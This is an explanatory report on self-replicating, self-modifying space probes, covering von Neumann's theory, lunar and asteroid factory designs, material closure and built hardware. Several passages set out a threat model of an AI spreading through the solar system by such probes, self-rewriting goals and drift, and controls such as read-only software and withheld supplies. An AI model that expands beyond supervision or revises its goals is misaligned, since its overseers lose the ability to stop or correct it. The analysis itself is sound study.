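# Self-replicating, self-modifying space probes and AI-driven expansion through the solar system

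## The probe, the argument for it, and the terms

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up mostly in proposals for exploring space cheaply and in arguments about why astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrials. Such a probe would also let an artificial intelligence (AI) spread through the solar system while needing very little from Earth after the first launch. A probe that could also repair and redesign itself seems well suited to this, but worrying for any civilisation in its path, including the one that launched it.

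A probe first matches orbits with an asteroid and anchors itself, because the gravity there is too weak to hold a machine down while it drills. It digs out rock and metal and refines them into *feedstock*, the metals, glass, silicon and volatiles (water and other substances that evaporate easily) that its factory can use. The factory turns the feedstock into girders, wire, motors and tanks, and robot arms assemble these into a second probe. The first probe then copies its software and plans into the second one's memory and launches it towards another asteroid, where the cycle starts again.

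In theory, asteroids suit this well. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) describes a typical asteroid as half iron-nickel-cobalt alloy and half silicate minerals, and identifies carbon-rich asteroids as a source of water, carbon and salts. A probe would therefore probably have to visit more than one kind of asteroid, or exchange materials with probes that had.

The *seed* is the first package of machinery sent out, from which all later copies descend, and its direct copies are the first *generation*. *Replication time* is how long one probe needs to produce one complete working copy. *Closure* is the share of a machine's own mass, parts or processes that it can supply without imports. The share can vary greatly depending on which of the three is counted. Computer chips, for example, weigh very little but take many difficult processes to make, so a probe could have high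 closure by mass and still be unable to complete a copy alone. Components that the probe can't make and must carry or receive are its *imported parts*.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Organisms reproduce without losing complexity, and von Neumann wanted to know how. There is an old reason to doubt that any machine could do the same. A machine that builds another presumably needs a complete plan of it plus the equipment to carry out the plan, so complexity ought to fall at every step, as it does when a machine tool makes something simpler than itself. Von Neumann first gave his answer in a lecture of September 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and then at more length in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

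The machine in von Neumann's Illinois lectures has four parts. A constructor builds any machine from a description, using parts in its surroundings. A copier duplicates a description. A controller switches the constructor and copier on at the right moments. The fourth part is a stored description of the other three.

Write M for the constructor, copier and controller together, and φ(M) for the description of M. Reproduction then goes like this:

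1. M + φ(M). The machine starts with one copy of its description.
2. M + φ(M) + φ(M). The copier makes a second copy.
3. M + M + φ(M). The constructor builds a new M, using up one copy of the description as it reads.
4. M, and separately M + φ(M). The controller attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

The parent ends up without a copy of the description. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures for publication, pointed out that making three copies instead of two leaves both machines complete. In the 1948 version, the machine builds before it copies, but the logic is the same. This hardly matters for a probe, since reading a computer file doesn't destroy it.

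Von Neumann's design uses the description of the machine, φ(M), twice. The constructor follows φ(M) as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a string of marks, without regard to what they mean. Because the new machine gets its plan from the copier, φ(M) can describe only M and leave itself out. Otherwise, a complete plan would seem to need a plan of the plan, and a plan of that, without end. The plan also can't fit inside the machine it describes. In the later version of his theory, where machines occupy a grid of square cells, a machine inside a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells, but describing it in his notation takes at least 2αβ + 12. The definition isn't circular, because an engineer can first specify all the machinery for an arbitrary target, and only afterwards feed it a description of itself.

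Von Neumann's machine works from a description instead of scanning its own body because probing a working machine disturbs it, whereas a description stays unchanged while the copier reads it. He also suspected that direct self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. Living cells turned out to use the same arrangement. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, match the constructor to ribosomes, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the description to the DNA itself, but acknowledge that real cells are more complicated.

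In this scheme, a machine passes on only the changes made to its description. If the parent's drill gets bent, the copy still gets a straight one, because the constructor works from the description. But if an error alters the drill's diameter in the description, the copier duplicates the error and every descendant gets the wrong drill. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal, since an error in the plan for the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce. But he allowed for extra equipment that plays no part in reproduction, and an error in the plan for that equipment can persist indefinitely. A probe must also edit the description to pass on deliberate improvements.

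Von Neumann also concluded that machines below some level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equals or superiors, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, given one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, cites work by the computer scientist Christopher Langton showing that a machine can reproduce without being a universal constructor, that is, without a general ability to build things. So a probe could in principle copy itself but make nothing else. The proposals in this literature nearly always give it the general ability anyway, because that is what makes it useful.

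The proof leaves out most of the engineering. Von Neumann's machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, so it never has to find or refine ore. He set fuel and energy aside for later, perhaps to be handled by adding a battery to the parts list. The parts behave exactly as defined, so they don't wear out. He acknowledged that this approach had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. When someone asked in 1948 whether damaged machines could repair themselves, he saw no obstacle in principle and attributed the difficulty to materials, since injured tissue tends to restore itself and metal mostly doesn't. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible for machines, but it gives no reason to think that a factory on an asteroid would work.

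### From automata to spacecraft

In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed automated messenger probes that would not reproduce. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) credits him with the first serious proposal for interstellar probes and summarises his reasoning. If civilisations are around 10 light-years apart, they should use radio. At around 100 light-years, a probe is the best way to explore and make contact. At around 1,000 light-years, contact is practically hopeless.

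By the late 1970s self-replicating robots were common in popular writing and had begun to appear in technical papers. Freitas and Merkle quote a contemporary as saying the concept had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". In 1980 Freitas combined Bracewell's probe with von Neumann's machine, using a modified version of Daedalus, an existing paper design for a fusion-powered starship. He put the generation time at roughly 1,000 years, assuming a tenfold improvement in human space and manufacturing technology. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, concluded that a non-reproducing alien probe found in the solar system would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years, and a self-reproducing one from much further away. In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group in Santa Clara sketched a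 lunar factory that could copy itself, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Replicating Systems Concepts*.

Also in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that extraterrestrials don't exist, since none of their self-replicating probes are here. His economic point matters more for this report. Whoever launches the first probe pays only for that one, because it and its copies build the rest from local material.

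Nearly all of this work concerns travel between stars. One exception is the physicist Freeman Dyson's "Astrochicken", a self-replicating craft that would explore the solar system as far out as Pluto and stay in contact with Earth.

### Which expansion, and which probe

Interstellar expansion differs enough from expansion within the solar system that claims about one often fail for the other. Ellery's interstellar calculation shows why. Each probe makes two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples each time, and he gets 424 billion probes after 24 generations. His formula sums the population over all generations, so it counts surviving probes repeatedly. Tripling alone gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, and his argument holds equally well with that figure. He assumes that replication takes a few years at most and the first trips take about 100 years, so travel time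 largely determines how fast the probes spread, and crossing the Galaxy takes about a million years.

Trips within the solar system take months or years, so replication time matters far more than it does for interstellar travel. A probe can get power from sunlight, at least in the inner regions, and radio signals reach it within hours. It could also keep receiving chips from Earth. A starship has none of these advantages, and believing that starships are impossible is no reason to doubt a probe that visits only asteroids.

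Copying software is also different from building machines, though the two are easily confused. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter describe a "travelling AI" that moves between star systems as a radio transmission. This is one of several possible missions they consider, and it needs a computer already waiting at the other end. Programs that reproduce their own code have existed for years, and copying one takes few resources, but building the receiving computer takes mines, refineries and a factory. An AI that copies itself onto a thousand servers has therefore not shown that it could build one server from rock. Easy copying does, however, make the hardware more valuable once it exists, because every probe can receive a better plan by radio.

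A probe has a *fixed design* if its hardware plans, software and goals stay as they were at launch. In *self-modification*, a probe deliberately changes its own hardware plans, software or goals. Accidental copying errors don't count as self-modification, but they too can cause *drift*, the gradual departure of later probes from the first one's design or goals.

Hein and Baxter describe two kinds of probe. Their "Explorer" carries out a mission its builders defined in advance and makes parts from stored instructions. Their "Philosopher" sets its own research programme, writes new instructions, and might replicate. The Explorer does badly wherever conditions differ from its training. Hein and Baxter express this as a limit in which its measured intelligence goes to zero as the environment becomes less and less like the solar system. This problem is serious at another star but much smaller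 in the asteroid belt, so the case for self-modification is weaker within the solar system than the interstellar literature suggests. There is still some case for it, because asteroids and comets differ a lot in composition and in how easily a machine can mine them.

The Philosopher's flexibility makes it harder to control. One way to build it would be a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the function that defines its reward, once it has proved that the rewrite will earn more reward. Hein and Baxter call the safety of such a system an open research question.

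Ellery thinks designers can avoid the problem. He argues that a replicator would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs to escape its programming, and that storing the software in read-only form prevents this. But elsewhere in the same paper, he writes that an interstellar probe needs to learn in order to cope with unfamiliar systems, and that its owners can keep it up to date by uploading new designs. These features are hard to combine. Read-only software can't learn, and if a probe accepts uploads, someone who breaks into its radio link could change it. A designer could lock some parts, such as the goals, and let others, such as the mining software, adapt, but this would work only if the locked parts stayed locked.

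*Autonomy* means that the probe operates without instructions or correction from those who launched it. It does not require self-modification, since a probe with a fixed design is fully autonomous once it has lost contact with Earth. A probe that redesigns itself but waits for approval of each change is not fully autonomous.

### The argument

The strategic case for the probe, as a vehicle for an AI, has four premises.

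1. The machine can be built. A probe can make working copies of itself from material in the solar system, with few or no imported parts.
2. Its numbers grow exponentially, and the replication time is short enough for the growth to matter.
3. An AI would have reason to use it, in preference to slower or more easily supervised ways of expanding.
4. It can keep working, and keep its purpose, far from home and over many generations.

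The conclusion is that any civilisation the probes meet, including the one that launched them, is safe only if the probes' goals make it safe or limits on the probes still hold after many generations. By then the civilisation may not be strong enough to protect itself.

The evidence for these premises is of very uneven quality. Design studies and built hardware bear on whether anyone can make the machine. The NASA group thought the goal worth pursuing but warned, in *Feasibility*, that a fully self-replicating factory would be "a tremendously complicated and difficult task". Partial success would count for something here. A probe that makes everything except its chips can still multiply until the chips run out, at which point whoever controls the supply can stop it. (This is one reason to care about exactly which parts are missing, and not just about the percentage.)

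A machine that copies itself multiplies exponentially for as long as each copy works and finds feedstock, but how fast it would multiply is an open question. For interstellar schemes, Freitas estimates a replication time of 1,000 years and Ellery a few years, which would lead to very different outcomes. Growth calculations can work out the consequences of an assumed replication time but can't confirm the assumption.

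The claim that an AI would choose this route rests only on strategic argument. Ellery lists reasons for a civilisation to send probes, including first-mover advantage and insurance against disaster at home, and an AI might have similar reasons. When others object that civilisations might hold back out of fear of the consequences, he replies that it takes only one that doesn't. That reply is reasonable for a galaxy with many civilisations, but much weaker for a single solar system with a handful of advanced AIs, where the question is what those particular systems would do.

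The last premise claims that the machines will keep working and that they will keep their purpose, and the first claim could be true without the second. Models of copying errors, simulations, and experience with machines that have run for years without anyone to fix them all bear on both claims. Some recent papers claim that any line of probes must fail after a certain number of generations. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) reopens that question. If the machines do break down, the danger is smaller. If they keep working but lose their purpose, neither the launching civilisation nor the AI gets what it wanted, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason not to launch. The absence of alien probes is less direct evidence, which bears on all the premises together, and mainly on their interstellar versions.

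Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, accepts that a wave of probes could do harm as well as good. On the argument above, the probes could do harm without being hostile, because they would compete with everyone else for feedstock and energy. If they keep their original purpose, the safety of a civilisation in their way depends on how carefully someone wrote that purpose down before launch, but even careful wording may not help if they revise it.

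## Design studies of self-replicating machines in space

Most of the evidence that anyone could build a self-replicating probe comes from paper designs. A design study can list what a self-copying factory needs and check that list against known physics, known chemistry and the composition of the ground. The main studies have found no physical law that rules the machine out. But they can't show that all the pieces would work together, and nobody has connected them and run them. Four designs show the range, from a 70 kg asteroid probe to a starship carrying a factory of more than 400 tonnes.

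### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne seed factory that lands on the Moon, spreads out into a disc 120 metres across, and then makes another 100 tonnes of its own components every year. Five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight and cast it into a floor of basalt slabs. Two mining robots, each a 2.2-tonne front loader, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul in about 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. One part of the factory sorts the soil into minerals with an electric field and dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. Another part casts components and trims them with lasers, and a third assembles them. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

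The NASA group chose both the 100-tonne mass and the one-year replication time in advance. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), 100 tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, NASA's administrator had used the figure in public, and it fell between earlier estimates for simpler lunar factories and for Freitas's interstellar probe. The group chose the replication time for similar reasons. It then estimated the subsystems one at a time, arriving at a total of 63 to 146 tonnes and a power requirement of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. These estimates are consistent with the assumed mass, but that is weaker support than an independent derivation would provide.

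The uncertainty is greatest in the sector that makes the parts, with mass estimates ranging from 137 kg to 20.4 tonnes, a factor of about 150. The group called its figures crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle.

A full description of the seed takes 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Control was a harder problem, because the mining robots needed vision and judgement beyond the AI of 1980. W. D. Carrier, the engineer whose strip-mining scheme the group adapted, doubted that a front loader could ever run automatically, but the group disagreed.

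### Closure by mass, parts and process

To work out closure by mass, the group asked how much soil the factory must dig for each kilogram of machine. For any one element, this *extraction ratio* is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant recovers, which the group set at 0.93 throughout. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the lunar maria (the dark plains), so a machine that is one-tenth aluminium has a ratio of about 1.6 for that element. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. A machine that is just one-hundredth copper has a ratio of about 750. If the plant takes every element from the same batch of soil, the hardest one to get determines how much the robots dig.

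Digging only 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machine would supply about 6% of the copper the new machine needs. If nothing else were short, closure by mass would still be 99%, even though the machine would have hardly any wiring.

The group ran the calculation on three lists of elements. A list of 84 elements, based on what American industry consumed in the 1970s, gave a ratio of 2,984. A simpler 28-element list gave 1,631. The lunar factory's own list, which the group had cut to 18 elements, gave 45. With all three lists, the factory passed 90% closure after digging between 2 and 14 kg per kilogram, so nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth might well be cheaper. Space engineers already called such imports "vitamin parts".

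The choice of elements also affects replication time. The group estimated that a factory able to extract all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process so much soil to get the rare ones. Extracting fewer elements could shorten that time by a factor of up to 1,000.

Having every element isn't enough, because the factory also needs a machine to make each part, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each one brings in m new kinds on average. The full list is then

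N (1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m), if m is less than 1.

The list doubles if m is 0.5 and grows tenfold if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends, and no finite factory can have closure by parts. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so some closed set of machines exists. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the group, and Wesley Darbro argued more generally that a finite number of parts needs only a finite number of machines. Their argument is correct, but it allows that number to be enormous. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and this is probably the biggest gap in the theoretical case for replication.

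Closure by process also includes the reagents, tools and time needed for production. A factory may be able to make every part, but make too few of them or make them too slowly. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) sets a demanding standard of nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, which covers every tool as well as every component. A factory that can make a gear but can't replace the cutter used to shape it fails this test when the cutter wears out.

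### REPRO, the interstellar probe

Freitas's 1980 starship design, REPRO, carries a seed factory. Freitas and Zachary give the seed's mass as 433 tonnes, and Ellery gives the payload as 450 tonnes. Most of the ship's mass is deuterium and helium-3 fuel, which its machines mine from the atmosphere of a giant planet. According to Valdes and Freitas, the seed lands on a rocky moon of such a planet, spends 500 years building a factory complex, and then produces one complete copy of the original machine every 500 years. The generation time is therefore about 1,000 years.

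That figure is a poor guide to replication inside the solar system, because REPRO's factory has to build and fuel a starship, which an asteroid probe doesn't. Freitas also based the factory's composition, including its list of 84 elements, on American industry. If the factory used lunar soil, it would have to process nearly 3,000 kg for every kilogram it built. A probe with simpler materials and no starship to build could replicate far faster, but the lunar factory's one-year replication time doesn't show how much faster, because the group assumed that figure.

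Ellery thinks modern methods would simplify REPRO a good deal. 3D printing would combine fabrication with assembly, electrochemistry would combine several processing stages, and making parts only when needed would remove the warehouse. But removing the warehouse would also make the system more vulnerable to interruptions. The NASA group included one in its lunar factory so that work could continue when part of the system slowed down or stopped, and a factory in space can't order missing parts from a supplier as one on Earth can.

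Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, object that the early interstellar proposals never described a system concretely enough to show it was feasible. They start from small spacecraft and technology that exists or nearly exists, and ask how much of itself such a probe could copy.

### A small probe that copies most of its mass

Borgue and Hein's probe weighs less than 100 kg, not counting the parts it stores for its copies. Its body is about the size of a very large suitcase, with 18 square metres of solar cells. A robot arm scoops metal powder from the surface of a metallic asteroid, and a carbon-rich asteroid supplies an organic binder. A 5 kg printer squeezes the mixture, called metal clay, into plates and brackets. Heating burns off the binder and fuses the metal, and the arm then assembles the pieces. The probe propels itself by heating water electrically and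 expelling it.

Their constraints led them to asteroids. Landing on a planet or large moon and taking off again needs too much propellant and too strong a structure. Asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium for nuclear power, so the probe has to stay close enough to the Sun for solar power. AI was the most prominent constraint, since in 2020 they thought no system could run a large factory unsupervised. That constraint is also the most likely to have eased since then. They give no replication time and acknowledge that they sacrificed detail about the replication process. For example, their list of modules has no separate entry for a furnace to fuse the printed parts.

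Borgue and Hein count 47 kg as copied and 23 kg as imported. That is 67% closure by mass, which they round to 70%, and even 67% looks too high. The 47 kg seems to consist of all the mining equipment (40 kg) and the whole printer (5 kg), plus about 2 kg of structure. But their list of things to bring from Earth includes the circuitry, power cables and electrical parts of the actuators in both modules, so the imported share must be more than 23 kg.

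A conventional probe with the same instruments would weigh 25 kg, so each copy saves only 2 kg of launch mass. On launch costs alone, Borgue and Hein calculate that their design becomes cheaper than conventional probes after about 17 replications. If the wiring and motor parts they overlooked weigh more than 2 kg, every copy needs more mass from Earth than a conventional probe, and the design never breaks even. They also calculate that it would break even after 7 replications if closure rose to 75%, and after 4 if it rose to 90%.

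### From ore to feedstock in Ellery's scheme

Ellery starts from a list of about two dozen materials that together serve every function a replicating machine needs, such as iron and aluminium for structures, nickel for wire, silicones for insulation and fused silica for lenses. He then chooses chemical reactions to produce them. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing. The reactions in his 2022 paper are for asteroid minerals, but olivine, pyroxene and anorthite are also common in lunar soil, so most of the reactions would also work there.

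1. *Ilmenite*, an oxide of iron and titanium, reacts with hydrogen: FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O. An electric current splits the water, which releases oxygen and returns the hydrogen. The 2016 paper takes this way of getting oxygen as a starting point.
2. *Olivine* comes in iron-rich and magnesium-rich forms. The iron-rich form reacts with water to give magnetite, silica and hydrogen: 3Fe₂SiO₄ + 2H₂O → 2Fe₃O₄ + 3SiO₂ + 2H₂. The magnesium-rich form reacts with methane to give silicon and magnesia: Mg₂SiO₄ + 2CH₄ → Si + 2MgO + 2CO + 4H₂. (Ellery prints a single H₂ here, but the equation needs four to balance.)
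3. *Pyroxene* reacts with hydrochloric acid and water to give magnesium chloride, talc and silicic acid, from which silica settles out. A calcium-bearing variety called augite gives calcium chloride, iron hydroxide, silicic acid and a clay. Alternatively, methane at 1,600 °C turns magnesium pyroxene straight into silicon and magnesia.
4. *Anorthite*, a silicate of calcium and aluminium, yields silica and alumina, and the alumina yields aluminium.
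5. *Nickel-iron metal*, which is plentiful on metallic asteroids, reacts with carbon monoxide to form compounds called carbonyls. Nickel does this at 55 °C and ordinary pressure, cobalt at 150 °C and 35 times that pressure, and iron at 175 °C and 100 times. The plant can therefore separate them one by one, then break each carbonyl down into pure metal and reusable carbon monoxide.

Ellery uses the FFC process to turn the oxides from the first four steps into metal. A block of pressed metal oxide serves as the negative electrode in a bath of molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000 °C. The current removes the oxygen from the block and leaves metal powder that a printer can use. At the positive electrode, which is graphite, the oxygen combines with carbon and leaves as carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide, so the electrode is gradually consumed.

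A lunar factory can't afford to lose the carbon. Ellery recovers it with the Sabatier reaction, which combines the carbon dioxide with hydrogen:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Heat then cracks the methane into hydrogen and carbon for a new electrode, and an electric current splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen. This recovers all the hydrogen, so the net result is that carbon dioxide becomes carbon and oxygen. Hydrochloric acid also circulates, to dissolve minerals and help make silicones. The calcium chloride bath isn't used up, and augite can supply more.

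Some of the elements in these loops are very scarce on the Moon. The figures below are calculated for materials on Ellery's list, using Freitas and Gilbreath's soil abundances and 93% recovery. For comparison, producing a kilogram of iron takes about 8 kg of soil, and a kilogram of aluminium takes about 16 kg.

| Element | Parts per million in mare soil | Soil needed for 1 kg | Uses in Ellery's scheme |
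|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 169 | 6 tonnes | wire, magnetic alloys, electronics |
| Carbon | 104 | 10 tonnes | electrodes, methane, carbon monoxide, silicones |
| Hydrogen | 55 | 20 tonnes | water, methane, acid |
| Cobalt | 40 | 27 tonnes | magnets, wiring alloy |
| Chlorine | 26 | 42 tonnes | acid, molten salt bath |
| Tungsten | 0.36 | 3,000 tonnes | vacuum-tube cathodes |
| Selenium | 0.31 | 3,500 tonnes | sensors |

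Recycling makes the shortage of scarce elements manageable for a factory that only runs. A factory that copies itself must also supply each copy with its own acid, salt bath and electrodes, so scarce elements limit replication even if recycling is perfect. In practice, recycling will lose some material. A plant that recovers 99% of its acid on each pass has only about 37% left after 100 passes.

The talc in step 3 is one such leak, because it contains bound hydrogen. Each tonne carries off about 5 kg of hydrogen, as much as the factory could recover from roughly 100 tonnes of average mare soil. Ellery suggests using talc as a solid lubricant, but a factory would soon have more than it could use. Ice near the lunar poles would ease the shortages. So would metal from asteroids that hit the Moon, because it would be far richer in nickel and cobalt than the soil. An asteroid probe could mine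 both ice and metal directly.

Energy raises a similar problem. Ellery proposes to generate electricity by thermionic conversion, in which a hot surface gives off electrons, and to store energy in flywheels. These would reuse the technology of his vacuum tubes and electric motors, which limits the number of new parts (m in the formula above). Ellery also thinks a factory could build nuclear reactors from lunar resources, modelled on Magnox, an early British design. Magnox reactors run on unenriched uranium, so the factory would not need the enrichment equipment that worried Borgue and Hein. But average mare soil contains only 0.8 parts per million of uranium, so the factory would have to process about 1,300 tonnes of soil for each kilogram, and a Magnox reactor needs many tonnes of uranium.

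Engineers on Earth know how to perform most of these steps separately. They don't yet know whether each step's output would stay pure enough for the next over years of operation in a dusty, low-gravity plant. Recycled acid, for example, becomes more contaminated with every pass. Equations on paper leave out such impurities, so they can't settle the question.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Making chips takes a series of processes that almost nothing else in the factory needs. The silicon has to be far purer than any structural metal. The plant has to add traces of boron or phosphorus in precise places, etch patterns much finer than a speck of dust, and keep dust out. Its equipment contains precision optics, vacuum pumps, sensors and chips, all of which a fully closed factory would also have to make.

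The easiest solution is to carry the chips. Borgue and Hein's probe carries them, along with solar cells, radios and sensors. Freitas and Merkle record the economic argument for this approach, which is that complex parts tend to be light and so cheap to launch, so replication should concentrate on the heavy, repetitive ones. But if each copy needs 23 kg of stored parts, a probe that makes 17 copies has to start with about 390 kg of them, several times its own weight. A design that printed its own solar cells and imported only chips could carry enough for far more copies.

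Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes, which are cruder than chips but don't need such demanding manufacturing conditions. Their tungsten cathodes, nickel grids and fused-silica or ceramic envelopes would all come from his existing list of materials, though he hasn't yet printed a tube. The tubes would also be too bulky to replace all of the NASA factory's electronics. Its computers needed about 15.5 billion bits to operate. With two tubes per bit, even at only one gram per tube, they would weigh about 31,000 tonnes, whereas the seed should weigh 100 tonnes. Magnetic memory could store many of those bits more compactly, but the processing would still be slow and heavy.

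To get around this, Ellery proposes building neural networks directly as analogue circuits, so that the strength of each connection is a physical property of the circuit, not a number in memory. He cites a proof that such networks can in principle compute anything a digital computer can, but the proof gives no useful indication of how fast or large they would be. These circuits might control a drill or a furnace, but they couldn't plausibly run a large present-day AI model, which depends on billions of stored numbers. So an AI could perhaps direct tube-based probes by radio, but it would need chips to travel aboard them.

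The remaining option, which the NASA group planned for, is to bring a small fabrication plant. The 18 elements and 11 process chemicals in the group's plan include the reagents for making microelectronics, and its mass table lists 3,000 kg for electronics fabrication, which the totals apparently leave out. Borgue and Hein rejected the idea for their probe because machines that print electronics weigh over 100 kg, more than the whole spacecraft, and would themselves be hard to copy.

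A large lunar factory has more room and could use old-fashioned chips. The NASA group thought that the computers of its time, or ones it could foresee, would be enough to run the factory, and a plant making such chips would be much simpler than one making current processors. This is probably the most promising route to full closure. But none of the four designs describes the chip plant in enough detail to show that the factory could build a second one. If it couldn't, its copy would have no way to make chips for the next factory.

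### Repair as partial replication

Freitas and Zachary define repair as anything a machine does to itself that doesn't increase the number of machines or its own designed mass or complexity. This includes replacing a part. To replace a worn bearing, a probe has to make a new one and fit it, which takes the same feedstock, printer and robot arm as building a copy. Ellery therefore treats repair as a subset of replication and says a replicator gets high reliability "for free".

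Repairing a machine is harder than assembling a new one. A factory puts new parts in known positions, but a repair robot must first find the fault, then take apart a machine that may be bent, dusty or jammed. The NASA group planned for some of this. Each mining robot has a camera on a long arm to inspect itself, the seed includes 4 tonnes of mobile robots for assembly and repair, and there are two miners partly so that one can take over from the other. Borgue and Hein suggest that future probes could use a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside the probe and helps to spot failures early. A small probe with one printer has a more basic problem, because it can't print a replacement if the printer breaks.

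In other ways repair is easier than replication. It needs only the parts that wear out, and only a few at a time, so a probe far from full closure could still keep itself going for a long time. But if a factory makes its own mass in parts every T years, and its parts last L years on average, replacements take up about T/L of its output. If T is one year and L is ten, repair takes a tenth of the output. If T rises to ten years, repair takes all of it, and the factory never finishes a copy.

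Imported parts also limit self-repair. Borgue and Hein's probe could print a replacement bracket but not a computer, and every spare computer it used on itself would mean one fewer copy. Radiation makes this worse because it damages electronics long before it harms steel. The NASA group planned to partly bury its factory's main computer in the lunar ground to protect it. A 70 kg probe that keeps moving between asteroids would have only the shielding it could carry.

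## Hardware built so far and company plans

Engineers have built machines that carry out some of the steps in these designs, but nobody has built one that can turn rock into a working copy of itself. Some machines make parts, others assemble parts that people made, and a few plants extract oxygen or metal from soil or air. How strongly each one supports the feasibility of self-replication depends mostly on what people or suppliers still had to provide. In 2025 and 2026, companies announced plans for projects far larger than anything built so far, most of them for purposes other than replication.

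### Printers and modular robots

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. The printer melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. In May 2008 one RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second, which started printing parts for a third soon after assembly. Not counting nuts, bolts and washers, the printer made about half of its own parts. People bought the motors, circuit boards, steel rods and filament, and assembled each printer by hand.

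Half is a generous figure because it counts a plastic bracket and a circuit board as one part each and leaves out fasteners, which the machine needs in large numbers and can't make. Closure by process is much lower because the printer can perform only one process.

RepRaps multiplied only because hobbyists supplied everything the printers couldn't make. RepRap's designers had little reason to push closure much further, since a motor from a shop is cheaper and better than anything a plastic printer could produce. Shop-bought parts wouldn't be available on an asteroid, so the incentives there would be different. RepRap's modest closure is therefore only weak evidence that higher closure is impossible.

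An ordinary machine shop comes closer, since about a dozen types of machine tool, such as lathes and milling machines, can together make nearly all of their own parts. The shop still needs skilled operators and outside supplies of steel and electricity. Its example suggests that a short list of machines is enough to make purely mechanical parts, though refining materials and making electronics probably require many more.

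Laboratory robots have mostly handled assembly but not the manufacture of parts. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built robots from identical 10 cm cubes, each with a motor, a processor, electromagnets to grip its neighbours and a copy of the plan. A tower of four cubes picked up fresh ones and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People put the fresh cubes at fixed pick-up points, and the table supplied the power. The robot made none of its own parts, so its closure was zero both by mass and by parts. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, demonstrated bar-shaped modules with magnetic ends that join into larger robots and add spare modules to themselves, but people had made those modules too.

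Assembly is easy when the parts are sophisticated enough. Like von Neumann's machine, the tower relies on ready-made parts. It consists of only four cubes, but each contains a processor, which a probe would have to make or import.

### Printed motors and electronics

Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada has worked on making the motors and circuits that RepRap builders buy. Drills, pumps, printers and robot arms consist largely of frames, motors and the circuits that control them, so a factory that could make motors and circuits would have most of what it needs to make these machines. In the late 2010s, Ellery and Eiben reported in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that their 3D-printed electric motor was nearly complete. They had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube.

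They had also built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. They had worked out the strength of each connection beforehand, so the circuit didn't learn on the robot. They presumably built it from bought components, since no printed tube was available. A factory controller would need far more than two neurons. For comparison, Ellery and Eiben mention a nematode worm with 302 neurons, which they suggest may be the minimum for a useful network, and a modest embedded processor with 2,200 logic gates.

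Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge that no two printed analogue circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs its connections adjusted after manufacture. But they want the connections to be fixed so that the machine can't learn things its owners didn't intend. A technician can make the adjustments in a laboratory, but in a self-copying factory another machine would have to make them for every copy.

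Their design also deliberately omits full closure. Sodium and chlorine would come from Earth, partly because they are scarce on the Moon and partly so that people on Earth could stop the machines by cutting off the supply. Without these elements, the factory could no longer make its hard magnets or silicones, or regenerate the molten bath it uses to extract metal. No complete machine exists yet, so its closure has not been measured.

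### Oxygen and metal from soil and air

The best test away from Earth was MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made oxygen from Martian air. It heated carbon dioxide to about 800 °C and used an electric current to split off oxygen (2CO₂ → 2CO + O₂). In 16 runs between 2021 and 2023 it made 122 grams, at up to 12 grams an hour. At that rate a kilogram would take about three and a half days. The rover supplied the power, and engineers on Earth scheduled the runs. MOXIE avoided most of the difficulties of mining because it didn't have to dig, crush or sort anything. Nothing it produced could be used as material for building another MOXIE.

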